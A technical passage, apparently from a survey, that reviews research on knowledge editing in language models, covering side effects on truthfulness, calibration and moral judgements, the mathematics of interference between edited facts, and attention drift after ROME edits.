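More recent work has mostly tried to reduce bias rather than check ordinary fact edits for it. *BiasEdit* (2025) uses model editing to remove stereotypes. Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested four debiasing techniques across ten models in *Targeted Bias Reduction Can Exacerbate Unmitigated LLM Biases* and found that reducing one type of bias often had unintended effects on others.

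## Tests of truthfulness, toxicity and refusal

An edit to the location of a company's headquarters should not affect whether a model repeats common myths, recognises hate speech or refuses a dangerous request. Researchers have tested truthfulness and hate speech recognition after ordinary fact edits and found some evidence that models become less truthful, but they have barely tested refusals. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) covers malicious edits, where the harm is intended rather than a side effect.

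### Safety scores after ordinary fact edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues ran two safety tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, on models after sequential CounterFact edits. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common false beliefs. In ToxiGen, the model classifies machine-written statements as hateful or not. In both tests, the model ranks fixed answers instead of writing text.

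The first table gives selected scores for base models, in per cent, with MMLU as a check on general ability.

| Model | Editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | None | 0 | 25.2 | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 20 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 50 | 24.1 | 41.0 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 100 | 27.3 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MEMIT | 50 | 24.0 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
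| LLaMA-2 7B | MEMIT | 100 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MEND | 1,000 | 24.9 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | KN | 10 | 23.5 | 43.3 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | KN | 50 | 24.0 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0 | 28.2 | 42.5 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 50 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 38.6 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 100 | 25.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 100 | 23.8 | 46.3 | 24.6 |

The second table covers the chat and instruction-tuned versions. It leaves out ROME's MMLU scores on LLaMA-2 chat, which may come from the wrong model.

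| Model | Editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 chat | None | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA-2 chat | ROME | 20 | 29.1 | 48.7 | – |
| LLaMA-2 chat | ROME | 50 | 25.0 | 49.6 | – |
| LLaMA-2 chat | ROME | 100 | 29.7 | 51.4 | – |
| LLaMA-2 chat | MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| LLaMA-2 chat | MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| LLaMA-2 chat | MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
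| Mistral instruct | None | 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Mistral instruct | ROME | 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| Mistral instruct | ROME | 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| Mistral instruct | ROME | 100 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| Mistral instruct | MEMIT | 50 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
| Mistral instruct | MEMIT | 100 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0 |

Both tables leave out PMET, whose safety scores for the base models are mostly identical to ROME's and may be a copying error.

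Li and colleagues conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety. The results at 20 edits only weakly support this. After 20 ROME edits, each version of LLaMA-2 answered nine fewer of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly, and the tuned Mistral answered four fewer. These drops are smaller than the sampling error of each score, which is at least 12 questions. At 50 edits, ROME's effect on the tuned models was much larger.

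### Why a broken model can score better

Several scores improved between 50 and 100 edits. Mistral's ToxiGen score, for example, rose from 42.5% to 56.7% under ROME while its MMLU score fell to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that such gains occur because the edits disrupt the model, and the pattern of scores supports this explanation.

Two ToxiGen scores, 43.3% and 56.7%, recur among the ruined models, and they add up to 100%. A model that gave the same answer to every statement would get one of these scores if 43.3% of the statements belonged to one class and the rest to the other. LLaMA-2 edited with KN had lost all measurable ability by the tenth edit, yet it scored 43.3% after 10 edits, 56.7% after 50 and 43.3% again after 500. It had probably switched from one fixed answer to the other and back.

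This also casts doubt on the scores of the unedited models. None of the four reached 56.7%, which a model can get without reading the statements, and the two base models were close to 43.3%. A test on which unedited models do this badly can't show whether editing harmed them. The scoring may also contain an error. Most of the published ToxiGen scores are multiples of 1/817, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but the paper lists 940 ToxiGen statements.

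TruthfulQA has a similar problem with the two base models, whose scores were so low before editing that they had little room to fall. LLaMA-2 scored 25.2% unedited and between 23% and 24% after KN had ruined it. Mistral fell from 28.2% to about 26%. The tuned models started higher, so their losses are more informative.

### Less truthful with ability intact

The best evidence that editing can reduce truthfulness comes from using MEMIT to edit LLaMA-2 chat. After 100 edits, the number of correct TruthfulQA answers fell from 247 to 202. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and CommonsenseQA all stayed within two points of the originals, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

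On the base model, the same number of MEMIT edits lowered the TruthfulQA score to 19.2%, below the score of the ruined models. Random answers would normally score higher, so the edited model seems to have selected false answers more often than chance. However, its GSM8K score had also fallen by about a third, so the edits had done some damage to its ability.

Mistral's instruction-tuned version shows a larger loss of truthfulness, but the result is less clear-cut because general ability also fell. After 50 ROME edits, its TruthfulQA score had fallen to 26.4%, slightly below that of the unedited base model. The instruction-tuned model scored 23.5% after 100 MEMIT edits had ruined it. With that score as the floor, the 50 ROME edits had removed about 80% of its margin on TruthfulQA, compared with about 43% of its margin above chance on MMLU.

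The content of the edits could also explain these losses. A model edited with 100 of CounterFact's falsehoods may become more likely to give false answers elsewhere. Repeating the test with true facts would separate this effect from any harm done by editing itself. A different set of false facts might also give a different result.

### Measuring refusals directly

Neither test measures whether a model resists malicious prompts or avoids producing harmful content, since a model can recognise a hateful statement and still write one when asked. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as covering both.

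A valid test would give the same dangerous requests to the unedited and edited models, let both write their answers, and sort these into refusals, harmful answers and unusable text. Suppose the unedited model refuses 95 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to five, while the edited model refuses 60, gives harmful answers to five and writes unusable text for 35. A tester who counted only refusals might conclude that the edit had weakened the model's safety training, while one who counted only harmful answers would see no change. Adding harmless requests would show whether the edited model had started to refuse those too.

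Each safety score should also come with an ability score from the same edited copy of the model. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, which studies edits meant to make a model safer, counts both repetitive and unsafe answers and plots the trade-off between them. Anand found that edited models became worse at choosing between their memory and misleading documents, and lists MMLU, calibration error and perplexity for all 57 versions of the Qwen model in the study. Anand's noise control would also help show whether any loss of refusals was specific to editing.

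No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested refusals after harmless fact edits. The closest evidence is on edited models that give more harmful answers. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024) reports that under 5% to almost 48% of answers changed from ethical to unethical after editing, depending on the topic and dataset. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) treats harmful answers from edited models as a known problem and tests a protective method on LLaMA-2 chat models edited with ROME. Neither study tests harmless edits separately, so it remains unknown whether correcting an ordinary fact weakens refusals.

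### Underconfidence in edited answers

A truthful model should also be well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration in ten models with single edits by ROME, MEND and IKE. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

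They grouped answers into ten bins by confidence, the probability the model gave to the answer. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A second score shows the direction of the error:

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) (conf(b) − acc(b))

Without the absolute value, the bins no longer matter, and MCS is the average confidence minus the accuracy. A negative value means the model is underconfident.

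The next table gives the results for LLaMA-3.2 3B on reworded prompts, in per cent. The unedited model had to give the old answer, and the edited versions had to give the new one. The confidence column is the sum of the published accuracy and MCS.

| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12.5 | 9.4 | −3.1 |
| ROME | 67.3 | 51.6 | −15.7 |
| MEND | 38.2 | 36.9 | −1.3 |
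| IKE | 84.6 | 68.8 | −15.8 |

ROME raised both the model's accuracy and its confidence, but accuracy rose more. On the same dataset, ROME lowered MCS on reworded prompts in all ten models and IKE lowered it in nine. MEND raised it in eight, though many of its edits had failed.

IKE changes no weights, so damage to the weights cannot explain its result. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that both methods only need to make the new answer more probable than its rivals, without raising its probability to match the model's accuracy. The shift can improve calibration if a model starts out overconfident, as LLaMA-2 chat did. LLaMA-2 chat's MCS moved from 10.4 to 3.0 points with ROME.

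Underconfidence matters in a help system that refers uncertain answers to a person, because the system would refer many correct answers. But these experiments test only the edited facts, so they do not show whether a model also becomes less confident about unedited facts.

### Spillover from edited moral judgements

Changing one moral judgement could affect others, just as changing one fact can affect related facts. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested this with about 1,200 GPT-4-generated edits based on four ethical theories. In one edit, cheating on an exam demonstrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The neighbourhood prompts describe different actions to which the original judgement should still apply.

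On GPT-2 XL, the usual locality score was the same for every editor, so Ripa and Davies instead used the average absolute change in the probability of a judgement. The changes were all close to zero. For the four theories combined, the average was 0.0004 with ROME, 0.0009 with LoRA and 0.0027 with IKE, and the highest value for any single theory was 0.0074.

These numbers may understate the spillover. If the unedited model gives "dishonesty" a probability of only 0.002 in some context, an edit that lowers that probability to zero changes it by only 0.002. Dividing each change by the starting probability would show whether this had happened. ROME's low score also partly reflects how narrow its edits were. They carried over to only 27% of prompts that reworded the action, so they were unlikely to affect prompts about different actions.

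LoRA's result is more informative because its edits carried over to 86% of the reworded actions and had little measured effect on other actions, but Ripa and Davies call their locality test limited. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) also reports little disruption to general knowledge and reasoning after edits to the moral behaviour of AI agents, but its tests of these abilities do not cover neighbouring moral judgements.

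### Invented explanations in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which gives them room to argue against an edit or invent support for it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, examined this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In their examples, the model usually began with the new answer, as the edit intended, and then went wrong:

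- One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert", then described Eteocles as a king of the Franks and settled on Clovis I as his father.
- Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model explained that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, then decided it was the name of the star, and finally answered "Hercules".
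- After an edit to the name of Kanye West's child, the model turned the new name into a film character played by West and answered a different question.

The Hercules answer is correct, so a test that checked only the final answer would record a failed edit and miss the invented star name. The Eteocles answer matches neither the old fact nor the new one.

Edits also succeeded less often on the reasoning model. AlphaEdit's success rate after a single edit was 43%, compared with 83% on LLaMA-3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of the same size. The reasoning process may override the edit, though the two models differ in other ways.

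A model can make such errors without losing general ability. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the reasoning model averaged 53.1% on five sets of mathematics problems, almost the same as its 53.5% before editing. But Ren and colleagues do not say which editor was used in each example or how often the model invented explanations.

They also do not show what the unedited model wrote for the same questions. Before any edit, it answered only 15.5% of the unrelated test questions correctly, so it may already have been inventing facts about obscure subjects. Comparing its reasoning before and after each edit, on both edited and unrelated facts, would show how much of the invention appeared only after editing.

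## Mathematical accounts of interference between facts

Behavioural tests show that an edit can change facts it should leave alone. The equation for a ROME edit shows how this happens inside the edited layer. It also gives a precise way to state several competing explanations of the damage.

### One edit and one unrelated fact

Let k be the key of a fact that nobody meant to edit. Before the edit, the layer turns k into Wk, and afterwards it turns k into W'k. Multiplying ROME's update by k gives the difference:

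W'k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the change that the edit makes to the edited fact's output. The fraction is a single number that depends on how much the two keys overlap, so the unrelated fact's output changes by a scaled copy of that vector. If the fraction is 0, the unrelated output stays the same, and if it is 1, the unrelated output shifts by as much as the edited one. A denominator near zero can make the fraction very large.

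In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1. The denominator is then 1, and the numerator is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.3, the edit that changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow would shift the output for the other, unrelated subject by 30% of the vector that makes the model produce "Glasgow".

This result is exact for a single ROME edit, because the layers below the edited one still produce the same keys. It does not predict whether the model's answer will change, which also depends on the later layers and on how much higher the right answer scored than the alternatives before the edit.

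### Adding up a hundred edits

In a sequence of edits, each one adds its own term. After n edits, the output for k has shifted by

Σᵢ₌₁…ₙ pᵢδᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction for edit i and δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own output. Suppose there are 100 edits, every pᵢ is 0.3 and every δᵢ has length 1. If the changes all point the same way, the lengths add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total length is about √100 × 0.3 = 3. Even then, the unrelated fact has shifted three times as far as a single edit shifts its own fact. A set of edits that gave many people the same new nationality would probably be closer to the aligned case.

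However, a cosine of 0.3 is high for unrelated directions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.01. With fractions that small, 100 randomly directed edits would shift the output by only about 0.1. Serious damage to a fact therefore requires unusually similar keys, many edits, changes that point in similar directions, or a combination of these.

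In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this sum to explain why long sequences of edits fail, and they also applied it to the edited facts. The first fact in a sequence receives interference from every later edit, while the last receives none. They state that interference grows linearly with the number of edits, but this holds only if the changes point in the same direction. If the directions are random, it grows with the square root of the number of edits.

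### More facts than dimensions

Hu and colleagues trace the interference to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three neurons can represent three features at right angles to one another, but six features have to overlap. To apply the idea to keys, they rewrite the fraction as

p = (C^(−½)k*)ᵀ(C^(−½)k) / ‖C^(−½)k*‖²

Multiplying the keys by C^(−½), called whitening, rescales the space so that the keys are spread equally in every direction. The fraction p is zero exactly when the two whitened keys are at right angles.

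A short calculation shows when interference becomes unavoidable. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and holds n keys that together span the space, and C is computed from those keys. Write pᵢⱼ for the fraction of edit i that reaches fact j. Then

Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢⱼ² = (1 − hᵢ) / hᵢ, where hᵢ = kᵢᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ

and the average of hᵢ over all the facts is d/n. With exactly as many keys as dimensions, every hᵢ is 1 and there is no interference. With 100,000 keys in 10,000 dimensions, the average is 0.1, and an edit with that value has squared fractions that add up to 9. Spread over the other keys, this is a typical p of only about 0.01. Superposition therefore guarantees some interference, but it does not guarantee that any one fact will suffer much.

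### Measured overlap between keys

Hu and colleagues measured p between pairs of 128 CounterFact facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They chose facts that every model could complete, took each key at the last token of the subject's name, and estimated C from Wikipedia. Every layer of every model had nonzero values of p between different facts, though most were close to zero and a few were large.

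In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had a p of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One pair was the same university listed twice. Others paired Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and Mac OS X 10.1 with Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model handles closely related facts in the same way.

A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so the feed-forward part of the first layer receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token, such as "ovsky" or "1", therefore have identical keys there. Hu and colleagues predict that changing Mayakovsky's native language in this layer would also change Bukovsky's. They are probably right, but editing methods rarely change the first layer. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J (counting from 0), where attention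 has already mixed in information from the rest of the name.

Their scaling claim is that larger models have less superposition. Some of the evidence is direct. In the first layer, the 20th-highest value of p was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. But the main evidence is that kurtosis tended to rise with size across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2 families. Kurtosis is

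E[(p − μ)⁴] / (E[(p − μ)²])²

where μ is the mean of p and E denotes an average. It measures how far the extreme values stand out from the rest. If every p were ten times larger, there would be far more interference but the kurtosis would be the same. The average of p² would be a better measure.

In benchmark tests by Li and colleagues, larger Pythia models did not consistently resist damage from editing better than smaller ones. These results also give little support to the idea that larger models are safer to edit because their keys overlap less.

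Hu and colleagues also found that whitened keys in the last layer of two LLaMA-3 models were mostly close to 90 degrees apart, while the original keys showed no such pattern. They interpret this as a sign that the models tend to store facts at right angles. But whitening itself tends to produce this result, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles.

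In a final experiment, GPT-J received successive ROME edits until it had forgotten a set of unrelated facts. Its confidence in the right answers fell gradually, as the sum predicts. But other kinds of accumulating damage would produce much the same decline, and the experiment did not test whether the facts with the highest p were forgotten first.

### AlphaEdit's projection

ROME's C⁻¹ discourages changes in directions that ordinary keys use heavily. AlphaEdit tries to prevent them altogether. It starts from K₀, its sample of keys from Wikipedia facts, and computes

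K₀K₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are directions, and the diagonal entries of Λ measure how large the keys' components are along each one. AlphaEdit keeps the directions whose entries fall below a threshold, usually 0.02. If Ū is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the projection matrix is P = ŪŪᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes its components along the other directions, where the keys have larger components.

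For a single edit, AlphaEdit shifts the output for another key k by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀPk) / (λ + k*ᵀPk*)

where λ sets a penalty on the size of the update. This is ROME's result with P in place of C⁻¹ and λ added to the denominator. If P removes k completely, the numerator is zero and the edit does not affect that fact.

Suppose P protects only the unrelated key k from the earlier example, whose cosine with k* is 0.3. P removes the part of k* that points along k, which leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95. With λ at zero, the edit can still fully succeed, but it needs a weight change about 5% larger. The edit can use only what remains of k*, so it needs a much larger weight change when P removes most of k* and is impossible when P removes all of it.

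Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, object that AlphaEdit computes P once, from the model's original keys, so the projection does not cover facts added by earlier edits. They measured the size of PKₚ, where Kₚ contains the keys of those edits, and found that it grew over sequences of up to 10,000 edits. Some growth is automatic, since every edit adds a column to Kₚ. Their own editor updates the projection after each batch:

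Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are the main directions that the newly edited keys use and that P did not already exclude. This protects the new facts but leaves fewer directions for later edits.

### The dispute over leakage

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, argue that the directions AlphaEdit needs do not exist. K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, which means the old keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit's threshold treats slight use as no use, so each edit leaks a little into the old facts. They define leakage as

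L = ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ contains the original outputs and Δ is the total weight change. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing. It was often higher than that of MEMIT, which uses no projection.

The threshold does limit leakage, but only in proportion to the size of the update. Because P keeps only directions with entries below 0.02,

L ≤ √0.02 × ‖Δ‖ ≈ 0.14‖Δ‖

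If the total weight change keeps growing, leakage can grow with it.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, BetaEdit, keeps the projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to old outputs. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to both the penalty and the projection. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits, LLaMA-3 edited with the full method scored 59.0 on MMLU. It scored 10.0 without the penalty, and the same when the projection no longer covered earlier edits. A model that always chose the same letter would also score 10.0 on their scale.

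They explain the benefit of protecting earlier edits partly by the size of the weight change. They prove that this protection makes the total change smaller, assuming no two updates work against each other. Doubling MEMIT's λ and trimming the updates with RECT are simpler ways to limit the change. Both slowed its growth somewhat but clearly reduced edit success.

*FisherEdit* questions whether AlphaEdit's projection has much effect. In LLaMA-3 8B, where the keys have 14,336 dimensions, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so the projection matrix P was almost the identity. Switching off the projection hardly changed edit success, paraphrase generalisation or locality for most values of λ.

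The value of λ mattered much more. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence and the edits failed, whereas at 0.001 and above the updates stayed bounded. Further increases had little effect, with the average of the three scores varying by at most 1.6 points on each of three models between 0.001 and 1. Regularisation therefore seems to need enough strength to keep the updates bounded, but not precise tuning.

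A matrix close to the identity could still give useful protection if the few directions it removes are the ones that old keys use most. The experiment with the projection switched off is therefore better evidence of whether the projection helps than the matrix's closeness to the identity. But that experiment used about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, and it measured locality by comparing the probabilities of two answers, which can miss serious damage. It therefore doesn't show whether the projection helps preserve general ability over longer sequences of edits.

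Strengthening the projection by lowering the threshold, so that P removed more directions, improved locality but sharply reduced edit success and generalisation. These losses occur when P removes much of k*.

The two critiques are compatible. A projection that removes a few dozen directions leaves thousands through which an edit can still affect other facts, and the size of that effect depends on the size of the update, which λ limits.

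### Weak directions in the output

Ren and colleagues propose a different explanation, which concerns the layer's outputs rather than its keys. They start from the idea that a model's internal representations suffer from dimensional collapse, meaning that they vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. To find these directions, they apply a singular value decomposition to a layer's outputs for n texts. If σ is the singular value of a direction, the output's typical size in that direction is σ/√n. An edit that shifts the output by c in the same direction causes a relative change of

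R = √n|c| / σ

A shift of 0.02 is a small disturbance in a direction where the typical size is 5, since R is 0.004. The same shift gives an R of 2 in a direction where the typical size is 0.01. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions spread through the later layers and eventually damage reasoning and unrelated knowledge.

The argument assumes that some directions have very small singular values, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay nearly the same during editing. Ren and colleagues tested all three assumptions, with mixed results.

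On the first, they estimated that the outputs of LLaMA-3.1 8B effectively use 3,249 of 4,096 directions in layer 5 but only 1,023 in the last layer, so "collapse" describes the last layer better than the layers that most editing methods change. The smallest singular value in layer 5 was about 57 million times smaller than the largest. That ratio exceeds the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so the smallest value may be partly rounding error.

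A test of the second assumption measured how far single edits shifted the outputs. The shifts were generally small in absolute terms, but R exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in most layers with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME. In layer 5, R averaged 339, almost entirely because of one direction where it was about 1.4 million.

The results also suggest that much of the measured shift did not come from the edits. In several layers, all three editors produced the same average shift to two decimal places, including 2.64 in layer 15 and 9.00 in layer 30. In layer 31, the shift dropped to between 0.03 and 0.53. Three different weight changes are unlikely to produce identical shifts, and a large shift in one layer should not almost disappear in the next. A mismatch between the texts used before and after editing could produce this pattern. Repeating the measurement on an unedited model would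 show how much of R is due to editing.

The third assumption held for the strongest directions but not for the weak ones. Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest output directions in layer 30 before and after AlphaEdit edits, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Damage that accumulates should not vanish after a second edit, so this score may be unstable too. Ren and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation for short sequences and expect real damage to be worse once the directions move.

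### Correlations with performance

To link R to behaviour, Ren and colleagues compared it with editing performance at several points in a sequence of edits. They took the median R in each layer, averaged it across the edited layers, and calculated its rank correlations with performance. Portability, in the last column, measures whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

| Editor | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality | Portability |
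|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

For ROME and MEMIT, performance was generally worse when R was higher. However, the published p-values imply only nine measurements per editor. Both R and the damage also tend to increase with the number of edits, so any quantity that grows during the sequence, including the edit count itself, could give similar correlations. A better test would compare models with the same number of edits but different values of R.

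None of AlphaEdit's correlations was statistically significant, and three of the four had the wrong sign. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection restricts updates to directions that interfere less. That would explain the stable performance, but it also means that R can rise without a matching drop in performance. They accept that a large R does not by itself cause a failure. A later layer responds to the actual shift rather than to R, so a tiny shift in a weak direction should matter only if later weights amplify it.

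### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A ROME update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, determines which other facts the edit affects, and the column, v* − Wk*, determines how their outputs change. Superposition and AlphaEdit's projection concern the row, while dimensional collapse concerns the column. Researchers could therefore change either vector without changing the other.

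If overlapping keys cause most of the damage, values of p calculated before an edit should predict which facts change, and making the keys more alike should increase the damage. Liu and colleagues made 300 sequential edits to LLaMA-3 using keys from either the last token of the subject's name or the last token of the prompt. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so these keys should be more alike. Neither version protected earlier edits. Edit success was 79.7% and the MMLU score was 57.0 with the subject's token, compared with 26.3% and 46.7 with the prompt's. The overlap explanation predicts this result, although the last token of a prompt may also be a worse place to store a fact.

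If weak output directions are the main problem, removing those components from v* − Wk* should prevent most of the damage, even though the edit would still affect the same facts. A change made only in the weak directions should also do substantial harm. Ren and colleagues did not run either experiment.

To test whether AlphaEdit's choice of protected directions matters, researchers could replace its projection matrix P with one that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, keep λ fixed, and run benchmarks over several thousand edits. If the choice matters, the random version should do more damage.

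In Anand's noise control, random noise matched in size to the cautious LoRA edits did much less harm than the edits did. This is evidence against the idea that only the size of the weight change matters.

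## Experiments on attention and internal representations

The equations for an edit don't cover the layers after the one it changes, but the model's answer also depends on how those layers use the new output. Several groups have traced the change through those later layers by recording or replacing parts of the computation.

Much depends on the attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention part. At the last token of a prompt, a head gives each token t a weight aₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

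Σ aₜuₜ

where uₜ is the information that the head reads from token t. A ROME edit changes the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name. This can change what later heads read there (uₜ), how strongly they attend to it (aₜ), or both.

### Attention drift

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, studied how attention weights change after single edits. They asked two kinds of question that mention the edited subject. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, one kind asks what colour the tower is. The other, as in CounterFact+, puts the edited sentence before a question about where the Louvre is. The model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new object, New York.

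Editing GPT-J with ROME lowered its score from 79.7% to 11.9% on the subject's other facts and from 62.0% to 30.4% on the neighbours. On the subject's other facts, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the right answer. Yao and colleagues had found that ROME preserved 79% of the subject's other attributes in the same model, so the result depends heavily on the questions and the scoring.

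To find where the error enters, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on a prompt and stored its layer outputs. They then ran the original model on the same prompt, replacing its outputs at one token in six neighbouring layers with the stored ones. Replacing feed-forward outputs near the edited layer lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.6 percentage points. Replacing attention outputs at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.7 points. The whole edit lowered it by 5.3 points, less than these two drops combined, which suggests that both replacements carry the same disturbance at different stages.

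One experiment measured attention drift as the KL divergence between the last token's attention weights before and after the edit, summed over heads and layers. The drift's correlation with the new object's probability was 0.49 for the neighbours and 0.62 for the subject's other facts. The size of the edited internal state correlated less strongly with that probability, at 0.01 and 0.31 respectively.

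The paper attributes most of the problem to a few attention heads that attend too strongly to the subject's last token. A measure based on the most affected head in each layer had correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The second correlation is lower than the one for overall drift, so the correlations alone do not show that those heads are the main source of the problem.

Patching provides stronger evidence. The researchers recorded the original model's attention weights for a prompt and inserted them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This reduced the new object's probability by 54% on the neighbours and 90% on the subject's other facts. It raised the correct answer's probability by 29% on the neighbours and more than eightfold, from a very low level, on the other facts. Restoring only the last token's attention to the subject's last token worked almost as well.

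Because the edited weights stayed in place, this experiment shows that the shift in attention causes much of the intrusion. It does not show whether the edit would still work under the same intervention, since all the test prompts were outside the edit's scope.

### A penalty on excess attention

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), limits the drift while the editor searches for the new value vector v*. It adds a penalty to the usual objective:

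L = L_edit + γ Σ D(A‖A′)

A and A′ are a head's pre-edit and post-edit attention weights at the last token, D is the KL divergence, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The sum covers only heads that attend to the subject's last token more strongly after the edit than any head in the same layer did before it. Restricting every head instead lowered both edit success and locality.

The table shows percentage scores for single edits. The edited-prompt and reworded-prompt columns show how often the new object was more probable than the old one.

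| Model | Version | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Subject's other facts | Neighbours after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
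| GPT-NeoX 20B | Unedited | 17.0 | 17.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME | 99.9 | 98.8 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.1 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

SADR recovered 52–60% of the loss on neighbours but only 23–29% of the loss on the subject's other facts. This difference fits the shared-key explanation, because reducing attention to the Eiffel Tower cannot restore any information about it that the edit has overwritten. Wang and colleagues also suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

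In the table, edit success drops by at most 0.2 points on the edited prompt and by about three points on reworded prompts. But these scores only compare two answers. The edits became noticeably weaker on reworded prompts, where the new object's average probability fell from 77% to 54% in GPT-J and from 64% to 47% in LLaMA-3. Editing time for GPT-J rose from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds.

The penalty also helped with MEND and WISE, though both still scored below 13% on the neighbours. Attention drift is therefore not limited to locate-then-edit methods.

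### Do edits need the extra attention?

In a smaller experiment on 100 ROME edits, Wang and colleagues prevented the search for v* from optimizing through the attention weights, though the weights could still change. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%. For these edits, success stayed at 100%, and the score on neighbours after the edited sentence rose from 16.0% to 40.3%. For the others, the neighbour score rose from 9.0% to 37.7%, but edit success fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Many edits can thus succeed without optimizing attention, while others depend on it.

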